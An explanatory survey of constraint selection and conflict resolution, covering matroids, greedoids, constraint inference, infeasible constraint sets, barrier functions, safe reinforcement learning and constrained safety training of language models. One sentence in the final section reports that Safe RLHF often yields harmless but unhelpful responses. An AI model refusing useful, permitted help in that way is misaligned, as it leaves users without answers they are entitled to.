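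A matroid is an independence system with the exchange property, which means that whenever one admissible set is larger than another, some item from the larger set can join the smaller one and keep it admissible. The detours lack this property because {Y, Z} is larger than {X}, but neither Y nor Z can join X. If each of the three detours took 5 minutes, any two would fit and the property would hold. A common reason the property fails is that requirements use unequal amounts of a shared allowance.

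### The Rado-Edmonds theorem

*For an independence system, greedy selection finds the most valuable admissible set for every choice of nonnegative worths if and only if the system is a matroid.*

Here the worth of a set is the sum of the worths of its items. *Matroid Polytopes* (Haws, 2009) gives a short proof in both directions.

Suppose first that the system is a matroid. The proof shows that the greedy set is always part of some best set. Let I be the greedy set so far, let B be a largest best set that contains I, and let y be the next item that the greedy method adds.

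1. If y is in B, then B also contains the enlarged greedy set.
2. If y is not in B, start from I and y together, and use the exchange property to add items from B until the set is as large as B. The result contains y and all of B except one item, z.
3. The greedy method could have added z instead of y, because I and z together are part of B. It preferred y, so y is worth at least as much as z.
4. The new set is therefore at least as valuable as B, and it contains the enlarged greedy set.

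When no more constraints can be added, the greedy set must be as large as the best set that contains it, so it is also a best set.

Now suppose the exchange property fails. Then there is an admissible set I with k items and a larger admissible set J, and no item of J outside I can be added to I. Suppose each item in I is worth k + 2, each remaining item in J is worth k + 1, and everything else is worth zero. The greedy method takes all of I and can then add only items worth zero, so its total is k(k + 2). But J has at least k + 1 items, so it is worth at least (k + 1)², which is larger by 1. For k = 1, the items are worth 3 and 2, and the totals are 3 and 4, as with the detours.

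The greedy method always gets at least q times the best total, where q is a number called the rank quotient, and for some worths it gets exactly that. *A Formal Analysis of Algorithms for Matroids and Greedoids* (Abdulaziz, Ammer and Rimpapa, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof. The rank quotient depends on the admissible sets within each group of items that can't be extended with other items from the group. Dividing the size of the smallest such set by the size of the largest gives a ratio for the group, and q is the lowest ratio over all groups. In a matroid, these sets all have the same size within a group, so q is 1.

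For the detours, q is 1/2, since {X} can't be extended and {Y, Z} has two items. The greedy method did better than this, getting 3 out of 4, but it would get barely more than half if X were worth 2.01. If X used up an allowance that could have covered ten small requirements, q would be 1/10.

### Requirements that have to be added in order

Some changes are possible only after others. The rule against standing still for more than 30 minutes needs a timer in the robot's state, so the timer and the rule together are admissible, but the rule alone isn't. This breaks the condition that every subset of an admissible set is admissible. A greedoid drops that condition but keeps the exchange property and still requires the empty set to be admissible. Every admissible set can then be built one item at a time, though not necessarily in every order.

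In *New polyhedral and algorithmic results on greedoids*, Szeszlér (2019) gives two graph algorithms as examples of greedy selection on a greedoid. Prim's algorithm grows a network of connections outward from a starting point, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths. In a greedoid, unlike in a matroid, the exchange property does not guarantee that greedy selection is optimal.

Suppose the designer has time for two changes. A speed cap is worth 2. The standing rule is worth 5 but needs the timer, which is worth nothing by itself. The greedy designer adds the speed cap first, which leaves time for the timer but not the standing rule, for a total of 2. Adding the timer and then the standing rule gives 5.

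Korte and Lovász, who introduced greedoids, found the exact condition under which greedy selection is always optimal when the worths of items add up. Suppose a partial selection A is part of a complete selection B, and an item x outside B could be added to A. Then B must contain an item y outside A that could also be added to A, and replacing y with x in B must leave a complete selection. In the example, A is empty, B is the timer with the standing rule, and x is the speed cap. The timer is the only item in B that could be added first, but replacing it with the speed cap would leave the standing rule without the timer it needs, so the condition fails.

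For objectives that aren't simple sums, they published a condition that turned out not to guarantee that the greedy method finds the best selection. It required that the best addition to a partial selection remain the best addition to any larger selection it can join. Szeszlér gives a counterexample in which a and b are alternatives and c can follow either. Alone, a has a value of 2 and b has a value of 1, but a with c has a value of 3 and b with c has a value of 4. The condition holds because c is the only possible addition after either start, but the greedy method begins with a and ends with 3 instead of 4.

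The error went unnoticed for almost 30 years and led to a false theorem about minimizing costs that build up along paths. Szeszlér gives a counterexample in which greedy selection costs 10 and the best selection costs 9. The corrected condition requires that if x is the best addition to A, then in any complete selection that contains A but not x, some item outside A can be replaced with x without lowering the value. Szeszlér proves that this condition is sufficient for greedy selection to be optimal on every greedoid. If it fails, greedy selection can miss the best selection on some smaller problem obtained from the original one. The theorem about path costs does hold for a narrower class of greedoids, which still covers Dijkstra's algorithm.

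### Quotas for a language-model agent

Several items are often worth less together than the sum of their separate values. A set function is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if adding an item to a set never increases the value by more than adding it to a subset would. If the function also never decreases as items are added, greedy selection under a matroid constraint achieves at least half of the best value. Continuous greedy, a more elaborate method, achieves at least 1 − 1/e of it, or about 63%.

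*Structured Personalization* (Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2025) uses these guarantees to choose which facts about a user to give to a language-model agent. More facts make the agent more helpful but disclose more about the user. Users can set nested quotas, such as at most three social media preferences, of which at most one concerns a professional network. The quotas form a matroid if every pair of categories is either nested or disjoint. Some facts make sense only alongside others, so selecting one also selects every fact it depends on.

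Platnick and colleagues compared greedy selection with the optimum on 5,000 small random problems, each with 14 items in four groups. The greedy method averaged 99.6% of the best value and never fell below 91.1%. These problems used an artificial measure of usefulness with exact diminishing returns and groups that didn't overlap, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works for real users.

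The model also has a serious gap as a safety mechanism, because quotas count only the facts the method selects, not the facts disclosed along with them. In one of the paper's examples, a consultant forbids sharing client names. A fact about a project looks harmless but depends on a fact that names the client. Even with a quota of zero on client names, the method can select the project fact and disclose the name. Platnick and colleagues' guarantees don't cover quotas on the full set of disclosed facts, which they leave to future work.

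The paper's longest worked example also fails the condition on categories. It allows at most two of LinkedIn, ResearchGate and Twitter, and at most one of Twitter and direct messaging. These categories overlap only in Twitter, so they are not nested as the paper says they are, and the exchange property fails. LinkedIn and Twitter are admissible together, and so are LinkedIn, ResearchGate and direct messaging, but neither ResearchGate nor direct messaging can be added to the smaller set. If LinkedIn and Twitter are worth 4 each and the other two 3 each, greedy selection gets 8 and the best set is worth 10.

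Greedy selection still has a weaker guarantee here, because the overlapping quotas form two matroid constraints that must both hold. *Approximately Supermodular Scheduling Subject to Matroid Constraints* (Chamon, Amice and Ribeiro, 2020) cites the result that, with P matroids and diminishing returns, greedy selection gets at least 1/(1 + P) of the best value. This guarantees a third of the best value for two matroids, compared with a half for one.

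### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer unwritten constraints from demonstrations by people who follow them. They assume that the model and the reward are known, and that the probability of a run is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. A constraint that removes runs with a total probability of m makes every remaining run 1/(1 − m) times as likely. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

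Suppose the model predicts that people cross the plaza on 50% of trips, use the arcade on 30% and take Main Street on 20%, but every observed trip uses Main Street. Closing the plaza raises the predicted share of Main Street to 40%. Closing the arcade as well raises it to 100%.

Finding the best combination of constraints is intractable for large problems, so Scobee and Sastry add them greedily:

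1. For each candidate, which forbids a single state, action or feature, calculate how much of the remaining probability it would remove.
2. Discard the candidates that would rule out a demonstration, and choose the one that removes the most.
3. If it would barely improve the match between predictions and demonstrations, stop. Otherwise, add it and return to step 1.

They measure the match by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

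Removed probability has diminishing returns, because a run can be removed only once. This gives a guarantee. Suppose the best i constraints would together remove a probability of M. At any step, they could still close the gap between M and what the greedy method has removed so far, so at least one of them closes 1/i of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After i steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/i)ⁱ M, so the greedy method has removed at least

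[1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ] M

This is 75% of M for two constraints, 67% for five and always more than 63%.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it bounds how much probability the constraints remove, while the aim is to make the demonstrations likely. If the best two constraints remove 90% of the probability, each demonstration becomes 10 times as likely. The greedy method is guaranteed to remove only 67.5%, which makes each demonstration about 3 times as likely. Over ten demonstrations, the two likelihoods differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The guarantee also doesn't imply that the inferred constraints are real.

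In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method correctly identified constraints on a feature, an action and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never do that anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, it matched the data closely but inferred many false constraints.

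Scobee and Sastry then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They had learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method identified some but not all of the obstacle's cells, and it added three false constraints. It never removes a constraint, so a false one added early stays in the set.

The method is exact only for deterministic environments, and it requires every demonstration to satisfy every constraint. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to random transitions and to limits on the probability of entering a state. In a grid where 10% of moves did not go as intended, the extended method recovered the true constraints in the demonstrated area by its fifth step. At the sixth, it picked a false constraint at the edge of that area and missed the true ones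 outside it.

For a designer, the missing constraints may matter more than the false ones. The method can detect a constraint only if that constraint changes what people do, so it tends to miss constraints that are slack for the demonstrated task. Leaving these out does no harm as long as the task stays the same. But if the robot gets a new destination, a missing constraint may start to bind, and the policy may violate it.

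### Why policy losses need not have diminishing returns

A similar guarantee may not hold when a designer chooses constraints by their effect on the robot's value, because the loss from a constraint can grow as others are added, as with the plaza and the arcade, or shrink when constraints overlap.

The same problem arises when the designer chooses which constraints to relax. Suppose two bridges on a faster route are closed, as is a footpath elsewhere, and the city offers to reopen any two of the three. Reopening both bridges would raise the robot's value from 72.9 to 81, but reopening only one would gain nothing. Reopening only the footpath would gain 1. A greedy designer therefore chooses the footpath first and then one bridge, which is useless without the other, so the total gain is 1 instead of 8.1.

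Chamon and colleagues study a related problem in control engineering, where a designer chooses which actuators to use at which times. The usual objective penalizes both errors and effort, and its improvements generally don't have diminishing returns. They measure how close the improvements come to diminishing returns with a number α between 0 and 1. Adding an item to a set must gain at least α times as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the first. They prove that greedy selection under P matroid constraints then gets at least α / (α + P) of the best possible improvement.

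With one matroid, the guarantee is a half for α = 1, a third for α = 0.5 and an eleventh for α = 0.1. Chamon and colleagues also derive a value of α for their control problem from the system's properties. For the bridges, α is zero because adding the first bridge gains nothing on its own but at least 7.1 after the second has been added, so there is no guarantee. An exchange step still helps, because replacing the footpath with the other bridge raises the gain from 1 to 8.1.

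## Finding and resolving constraints that cannot all be met

If no policy meets every constraint, no joint optimum exists, and the designer has to change the constraints before improving the policy. Checking each new constraint against each old one can miss this conflict. Suppose a robot can carry parcels between two offices through a busy corridor or across a courtyard.

| Speed | Through the corridor | Around it |
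|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 parcels an hour | 7 parcels an hour |
| Slow | 6 parcels an hour | 4 parcels an hour |

The manager wants at least 5 parcels an hour. Later rules require the robot always to go slowly and always to avoid the corridor. Any two of these requirements can be met together. Going slowly through the corridor meets the parcel target and the speed rule, going fast around it meets the target and the corridor rule, and going slowly around it meets both safety rules. But only the last option meets both safety rules, and it delivers 4 parcels an hour, so no policy meets all three requirements.

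### Finding the conflict by deletion

An irreducible infeasible set (IIS) is a set of constraints that no policy can meet together, although removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. The three requirements form an IIS. On a longer list, the designer first has to separate the constraints in the conflict from the harmless ones. The deletion filter, which Chinneck and Dravnieks introduced in 1991, does this as follows:

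1. Remove one constraint from the list.
2. If some policy meets all the others, put the constraint back. Otherwise, leave it out for good.
3. Continue until every constraint has had one test.

Suppose the robot must also finish each shift with a fifth of its battery left, which it can do at either speed and on either route.

| Constraint removed | Does any policy meet the rest? | Result |
|---|---|---|
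| Parcel target | Yes, slow and around | Put back |
| Battery rule | No | Leave out |
| Speed rule | Yes, fast and around | Put back |
| Corridor rule | Yes, slow and through | Put back |

The filter ends with the three conflicting requirements. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) notes that one pass always finds an IIS. When the filter puts a constraint back, some policy meets all the others still on the list. Later removals only shorten the list, so the same policy still meets the others that remain.

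### Why the largest satisfiable set is hard to find

If the residents also ask the robot to stay out of the courtyard, this creates a second IIS, because the robot has to use either the corridor or the courtyard. Dropping the corridor rule resolves both conflicts, while dropping the speed rule resolves only the original one. Without the corridor rule, the robot can go slowly through the corridor and deliver 6 parcels.

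*A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) explains that the designer has to remove at least one constraint from every IIS to make a list satisfiable. Removing as few as possible leaves the largest satisfiable set, but finding that set is NP-hard even for linear constraints, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* (2021) notes that exact methods work only for relatively small problems.

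One difficulty is that even a small problem can have many conflicts. If a robot has 10 spare minutes and 20 requested detours of one minute each, any 11 detours form an IIS with the time limit, so there are 167,960 IISs. This case is easy because the detours are interchangeable, but in general the designer has to work out which constraints appear in many conflicts. Commercial and academic solvers can find individual conflicts, but *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) notes that they generally don't guarantee finding the smallest one.

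A designer who adds constraints one at a time can repair conflicts more easily. If the old list was satisfiable, every conflict includes the new constraint, so rejecting it always works. But this approach is greedy, and its result depends on the order in which constraints are added. If the corridor rule comes first and the parcel target second, the designer has to reject both the speed rule and the courtyard rule, even though the robot could have met the other three constraints without the corridor rule.

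### Asking which side effects are acceptable

Sometimes a robot follows a constraint only because the user hasn't said whether it matters. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that has to reach a goal without side effects its user would object to, such as dirtying a carpet. The robot treats every side effect as forbidden until the user allows it.

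The robot solves a linear program that sets the occupancy of states with forbidden side effects to zero and requires a minimum occupancy of the goal. If the program has no solution, the robot asks the user about one side effect at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. It aims to ask as few questions as possible on average, given a probability that the user will allow each side effect.

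In one of their examples, restated here with objects in place of symbols, two routes lead to a light switch. Both cross a carpet, but one also requires moving a box and the other opening a door. The IISs are the carpet alone, and the box and door together. The robot can find a safe policy once the user has allowed at least one thing in every IIS, and it can prove that none exists once the user has forbidden at least one thing on every route.

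Each answer can therefore make progress toward one of two conclusions. The simpler of their two methods asks about the side effect with the highest score:

score = P(allowed) × share of IISs that contain it + P(forbidden) × share of routes that need it

The shares count only the IISs and routes that are still unresolved. If the user allows the carpet with probability 0.5 and the box and the door with probability 0.6 each, the carpet scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 and the others score 0.5. So the robot asks about the carpet first and needs 1.7 questions on average, which is optimal. If it instead picked the route most likely to be safe and started with the side effect the user is most likely to allow on that route, it would need 2.24 on average.

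The simple score does worse if the user has a 0.9 probability of allowing changes to the carpet and a 0.1 probability each for the box and the door. It still starts with the carpet and needs 2.71 questions on average. The other method estimates how many questions will remain after each possible answer. It starts with the box, because the user will probably forbid changes to both the box and the door, and needs 2.09 questions on average.

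Zhang, Durfee and Singh prove that progress toward each conclusion has an adaptive form of diminishing returns. Greedy questioning would therefore be close to optimal if the robot knew in advance which conclusion was true. It doesn't, and neither method has a proven bound on the number of questions.

Their formula for listing the IISs also misses some, because it accepts only sets that share exactly one side effect with each route. Suppose one route needs the carpet and box, another needs the box and door, and a third needs the carpet and door. Any two of the three objects then form an IIS, but the formula finds none, so the robot would conclude that a safe policy exists without asking any questions. Solving the linear program again after each answer, as they do in their larger tests, prevents this mistake.

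In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both methods needed nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal question took about 41 seconds, far longer than either method took. The robot stops at the first safe policy it finds, which may be worse than the joint optimum because the robot still avoids every side effect it hasn't asked about. To do better, the robot has to ask more questions.

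### Barrier functions that demand opposite inputs

Robots with continuous motion can face conflicts that appear only in certain states. Many of their safety filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. In every state, some control input has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it, so it never crosses.

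Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* that some input can satisfy each barrier function even when no single input satisfies them all. Suppose a robot is 0.4 meters from a wall, and a cart 0.3 meters behind the robot is rolling toward it at 1 meter per second. The robot chooses its speed u toward the wall. With α = 1, the cart's barrier function requires u ≥ 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the wall's requires u ≤ 0.4.

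The conflict may come from the choice of α. If the cart stops half a meter from the wall, there is enough room for a small robot. With α = 2, the conditions become u ≥ 0.4 and u ≤ 0.8, which are compatible and remain so until the cart stops.

Adding the two conditions cancels u and leaves α × 0.7 ≥ 1, which is false for α = 1 and true for α = 2. Farkas's lemma extends this test to any number of linear conditions. The conditions are incompatible exactly when adding them with some nonnegative weights cancels the inputs and leaves a false statement. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds on this lemma to check compatibility while a system is running.

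### Conditions that guarantee compatibility

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) proves that upper and lower limits on several quantities never conflict if the system has as many inputs as limited quantities and can steer each quantity independently. For example, a simplified drone with two inputs, thrust and turning force, can keep both its height and its tilt within limits, as long as the tilt stays below 90 degrees.

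They also bound the loss in performance for a controller that tracks a target. The tracking error is at most a term that fades over time plus a lasting term proportional to the filter's largest correction. But the bound doesn't separate avoidable from unavoidable loss. In their drone simulation, the target positions lie outside the permitted region, so even the best safe controller would miss them.

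Their theorem assumes unlimited inputs, whereas real motors have limits. Spiller, Isbono and Schitz (2025), in *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints*, include both input limits and disturbances such as wind. They study a vehicle that has to stay between two limits a distance L apart. If it starts in a suitable state, the barrier functions stay compatible when both use the same α and

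α ≥ 2w √(2 / (L a))

Here w is the largest disturbance, and a is the acceleration the vehicle can guarantee in either direction in the worst case. In the paper's example, an aircraft changes altitude within a band 20 meters wide, with w = 5 and a = 0.133 meters per second squared, so α has to be at least 8.7. If a new rule narrowed the band to 5 meters, the minimum α would double. Adding a constraint can therefore force the designer to retune the barrier function for an existing one.

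### When a rule arrives too late

A rule that can be satisfied in general may be impossible to satisfy if it is added while the system is already moving. In the earlier braking example, a robot at speed 3 had to be at least 4 cells from a barrier. If someone puts up a barrier 3 cells ahead of it, the robot can't avoid a crash, although it could have with earlier warning.

Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the vehicle's field of view as forbidden and keep the old filter until the new one covers the vehicle's current state. The old filter remains safe because it never lets the vehicle leave the area that was visible when that filter took over, and any obstacle discovered since then must lie outside that area. The old filter also always leaves the vehicle an allowed action while it waits for the handover. The proof requires that obstacles don't move and that the first filter covers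 the starting state.

The guarantee limits what the robot can do. Under the braking rules above, a robot that could see only two cells ahead could never drive at speed 3, even on an empty street, because the next cell beyond its view might contain a barrier. The method also doesn't cover a new rule that closes part of the area already in view. If a city closes a plaza while a robot is crossing it, the old filter keeps the robot safe under the old rules but may let it stay in the plaza.

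### Minimizing harm until safety is possible again

If a violation has become unavoidable, the constrained problem has no solution, and the policy needs a different objective. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) proposes RESPO, a method whose objective depends on the current state. If some policy can avoid all violations from that state, RESPO maximizes reward subject to having none. Otherwise, it minimizes the discounted total of violations.

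An earlier method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), minimizes the largest future violation instead. Suppose a robot's current violation has a severity of 3. The largest violation is then 3 whether the robot leaves the unsafe region immediately or stays at a severity of 2 forever, so RCRL may let it stay, while RESPO favors leaving.

Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, the optimal policy returns to safety whenever any policy can, if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. Suppose a robot incurs a severity of 1 for each step it stays in a crowd, and the only way out takes one step with a severity of 10. The total discounted severity is 1/(1 − γ) for staying and 10 for leaving, so the robot leaves only if γ is above 0.9. Minimizing the peak severity instead would keep it in the crowd. That may be the better choice if severity measures the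 force of a collision, because many light contacts can do less harm than one hard impact.

In random environments, RESPO estimates the probability that even the safest policy will cause a violation, and uses that probability to weight the two objectives. Training provably converges to a locally optimal policy, which may not be the joint optimum. On six simulated tasks, RESPO generally earned the most reward of the safety methods, with few or no violations. Where another safety method earned more, it had several times as many violations.

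More recent work has often returned to the peak. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) minimizes the worst future violation from states where safety is impossible. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, do the same with a learned filter, so the task policy itself trains only on reward. The filter minimizes

(size of the correction)² + λ × (predicted peak harm above the safe limit)

If a safe action exists, a large λ makes the filter choose one close to the proposal. If none exists, the same formula leads the filter toward the action with the least predicted harm. If the filter minimizes the formula exactly, the predicted harm of its chosen action exceeds the lowest possible by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. On a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering a protected area, the method had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered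 return. The robot learned to respond to a hard push by giving up its balance and falling away from the area.

These methods must also learn which states are still safe. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes an average, so it can neglect rare states. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore train on difficult starting conditions while learning which of them are feasible. Their policies covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best existing method.

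### Dropping, relaxing or ranking

When the rules themselves conflict, someone has to decide which one gives way. The designer can drop a rule completely, relax it by some amount, or rank the rules. For the three original parcel requirements, dropping and relaxing have these results:

| Change | Behavior | Parcels an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the speed rule | Always fast and around | 7 |
| Drop the corridor rule | Always slow and through | 6 |
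| Drop the parcel target | Always slow and around | 4 |
| Relax the speed rule | Fast and around 1/3 of the time, otherwise slow and around | 5 |
| Relax the corridor rule | Slow and through 1/2 of the time, otherwise slow and around | 5 |
| Relax both safety rules equally | Fast and through 1/6 of the time, otherwise slow and around | 5 |

Dropping a rule keeps the others fully in force, but it can give up more than necessary. The robot needs to go fast only a third of the time to meet the target, but without the speed rule it goes fast all the time.

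Relaxing constraints allows only as much violation as the target requires. A common method adds a slack variable to each constraint to measure its violation, then penalizes the slack. Rousseas and colleagues warn that this can violate many constraints slightly when the designer would rather satisfy as many as possible. In the table, the smallest equal violation of both safety rules sends the robot through the busy corridor at full speed, the one behavior that both rules were meant to prevent. Spiller and colleagues add that giving some slack variables larger penalties prioritizes their constraints but no longer guarantees that any relaxed constraint holds.

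Designers can protect the most important rules by making them hard constraints and dropping only soft ones. This works only if the hard constraints are compatible with each other, which Rousseas and colleagues assume. A set of soft constraints that the system can meet now may become impossible to meet a moment later, so *Algorithms for Finding Compatible Constraints in Receding-Horizon Control of Dynamical Systems* (2023) looks for the largest set that the system can meet over a whole planning period. This problem is also NP-hard.

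If the rules matter equally, the designer can require any two of the three. The best parcel policy is then to go fast around the corridor, for 7 parcels. Ong and colleagues enforce this kind of requirement with one condition per constraint, so they don't need to list every combination. Requiring only some of the constraints suits a group of drones in which at least three of five must watch an area, but it doesn't suit rules that protect different people, because the robot could repeatedly break the same person's rule.

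A priority order also settles the conflict. If the corridor rule ranks first, the parcel target second and the speed rule last, the robot goes fast around the corridor. If the speed rule ranks above the target, it goes slowly around and delivers 4 parcels. Ganai and colleagues tested such an order on two simulated drones flying through a narrow tunnel. Avoiding the walls ranked first and staying at least 0.5 meters apart second, while staying within 0.8 meters of each other to communicate was a soft constraint. The drones went through one at a time, never touched the walls and almost always kept their minimum distance, but they broke the communication rule while one waited for the other.

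## Adding safety constraints to a trained language model

A language model is also a policy, where the state is the user's prompt and the action is a whole response. Each prompt involves a single decision, so discounting is unnecessary. Developers usually add safety requirements after the model can write, reason and follow instructions, often over several rounds of training. Each round can reduce the model's abilities or undo gains from an earlier round.

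In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network learns from their choices to score any response. A developer can train one scoring network for helpfulness and one for each safety property. The scores are imperfect, and optimizing a model too strongly for them makes it worse by human standards, so the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

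### How a limit on unsafe output changes the probabilities

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, study a problem equivalent to

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to E[ gⱼ(x, y) ] ≥ bⱼ for every safety property j

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the helpfulness score, gⱼ is a safety score and bⱼ is its required average. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π / π_ref) over responses from π, and β sets the size of the penalty.

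With fixed multipliers λⱼ, the candidate for the best policy is

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r + Σ λⱼ gⱼ) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the Lagrangian for one prompt gives, apart from a constant,

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the only optimal policy for these multipliers. The ties that complicate primal-dual training for robots therefore can't occur here.

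Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the model has already learned to be helpful, so its current probabilities reflect the helpfulness score. It gives one of three responses:

- Response A states a dangerous dose, with probability 0.6.
- Response B gives safe advice but recommends a brand, with probability 0.3.
- Response C gives safe advice and refers the user to a pharmacist, with probability 0.1.

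The developer limits the probability of unsafe output to 0.1. If A has a safety score of 0 and B and C each have a score of 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities of B and C by the same factor. A factor of 13.5 gives weights of 0.6, 4.05 and 1.35. Dividing these by their sum, 6, gives new probabilities of 0.1, 0.675 and 0.225. The constraint's multiplier is β ln 13.5, or about 2.6β.

B is still three times as likely as C, because the formula preserves the relative probabilities of equally safe responses. If every response to a math question is equally safe, the factor cancels out and the model answers that question exactly as before. In this ideal case, a safety limit doesn't reduce mathematical ability, so when a real model gets worse at math after safety training, the loss is avoidable in principle, like the robot's detour through the alley.

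### Why one round per rule is not enough

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so a developer can apply the factors one after another. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, prove that training for helpfulness with penalty β, and then training the result for safety with penalty β/λ, gives the joint optimum if λ is the optimal multiplier. The steps can be done in either order, and the theorem extends to several safety scores. But each multiplier must be the optimal one for the full set of constraints, which a developer who adds constraints one at a time doesn't know in advance.

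Suppose a second rule allows brand recommendations in at most half of the responses. The original model recommended a brand only 30% of the time, so the rule would have been slack. After the first round of safety training, the share is 67.5%. Moving to the nearest distribution that meets the brand rule, as measured by the divergence, breaks the dose limit again. Alternating between the two rules repairs this:

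| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Dose limit | 0.100 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Brand limit | 0.154 | 0.500 | 0.346 |
| Dose limit | 0.100 | 0.532 | 0.368 |
| Brand limit | 0.107 | 0.500 | 0.393 |
| Dose limit | 0.100 | 0.504 | 0.396 |
| Joint optimum | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

At the joint optimum, the multiplier on the dose limit is 3.2β. Adding the second rule made the old value of 2.6β too low, just as the market charge became too low in the three-route problem.

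Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, proves that such cycling converges to the joint solution for any number of linear equality constraints on a finite set of outcomes. Some distribution has to meet all the constraints without using outcomes that the starting distribution rules out. The proof relies on an analogue of Pythagoras's theorem. If P is any distribution that meets the constraint of the current step, then

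KL(P ‖ old) = KL(P ‖ new) + KL(new ‖ old)

The last term is the same for every such P, so the joint solution nearest to the old distribution is also nearest to the new one, and the target stays the same at every step. Each step reduces the divergence from the target by exactly the size of the step. The steps must therefore shrink to zero, and the limiting distribution meets every constraint. Csiszar's theorem covers the example because each rule is violated just before it is applied, so both rules act as equalities throughout.

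### When an old rule becomes slack

With inequality constraints, cycling through the rules can stop at the wrong answer. Suppose the developer starts again from the original model and first limits brand recommendations to 15%, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.729, 0.15 and 0.121. A later rule requires 90% of responses to refer the user to a pharmacist, which changes the probabilities to 0.083, 0.017 and 0.9. Both rules now hold, so further cycling changes nothing. But the pharmacist rule alone would have given 0.067, 0.033 and 0.9, which also meets the brand limit and is closer to the original model. The brand limit no longer binds, but its old adjustment still shifts probability from B to A, so the model states a dangerous dose in 8.3% of responses instead of 6.7%.

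*An iterative procedure for general probability measures to obtain I-projections onto intersections* (Bhattacharya, 2006) gives a continuous example. It starts from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and requires the averages of X and X² to both be at least 0.7. The second requirement implies the first, because X is never smaller than X² in this range. The correct density is proportional to exp(3.932x²), but successive projections end with one proportional to exp(2.672x + 1.943x²), which still gives weight to the redundant requirement on X.

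Dykstra's algorithm corrects this by removing a constraint's previous adjustment before applying the constraint again. In the medicine example, the second cycle starts by undoing the brand adjustment. The share of B rises to only 4%, well under the limit, so the adjustment stays off. The algorithm then undoes and recomputes the pharmacist adjustment, which gives the joint optimum. *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* (2014) states that Dykstra's algorithm converges to the joint projection, whereas plain cycling generally doesn't if the sets are not defined by equalities.

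For a language model, the adjustment is the ratio of a response's probability after a round of training to its probability before. A developer who keeps only the latest model can't remove the adjustment. Saving the model before and after each round would preserve the ratio, although a trained network only approximates the adjustment the theory calls for.

### Finding the multipliers before training

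Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023, applying primal-dual training to language models. It learns separate scores for helpfulness and safety, then adjusts the model and the multiplier together. Wachi, Tran and colleagues describe it as complex and unstable, and note that it often produces harmless but unhelpful responses.

Huang, Li and colleagues avoid the alternation by computing the multipliers first. The formula for π_λ turns the dual into an explicit function of the multipliers, so the developer can estimate it from saved responses of the reference model. In the medicine example with the dose limit alone, the function is

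β ln(0.6 + 0.4 exp(λ/β)) − 0.9λ

Its minimum is −0.55β, at λ = 2.6β, so the developer knows before training anything that the limit lowers the best objective by 0.55β.

The method then needs only one training run, with the multipliers fixed. One version, MoCAN, uses scoring networks. Another, PeCAN, uses models trained separately on each kind of preference. Both finish with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

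This approach suits a developer who expects to add more rules. For each new rule, the developer can score the saved responses for the new property, recompute all the multipliers, and train once from the original reference model. No earlier adjustment carries over, so in theory the result is the joint optimum regardless of the order in which the rules are added. The experiments didn't test this, because they used only one safety constraint. Huang, Li and colleagues estimated the dual for Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. The predicted safety gains closely matched the measured ones for eight different safety requirements. Larger multipliers generally made the model safer and less helpful.

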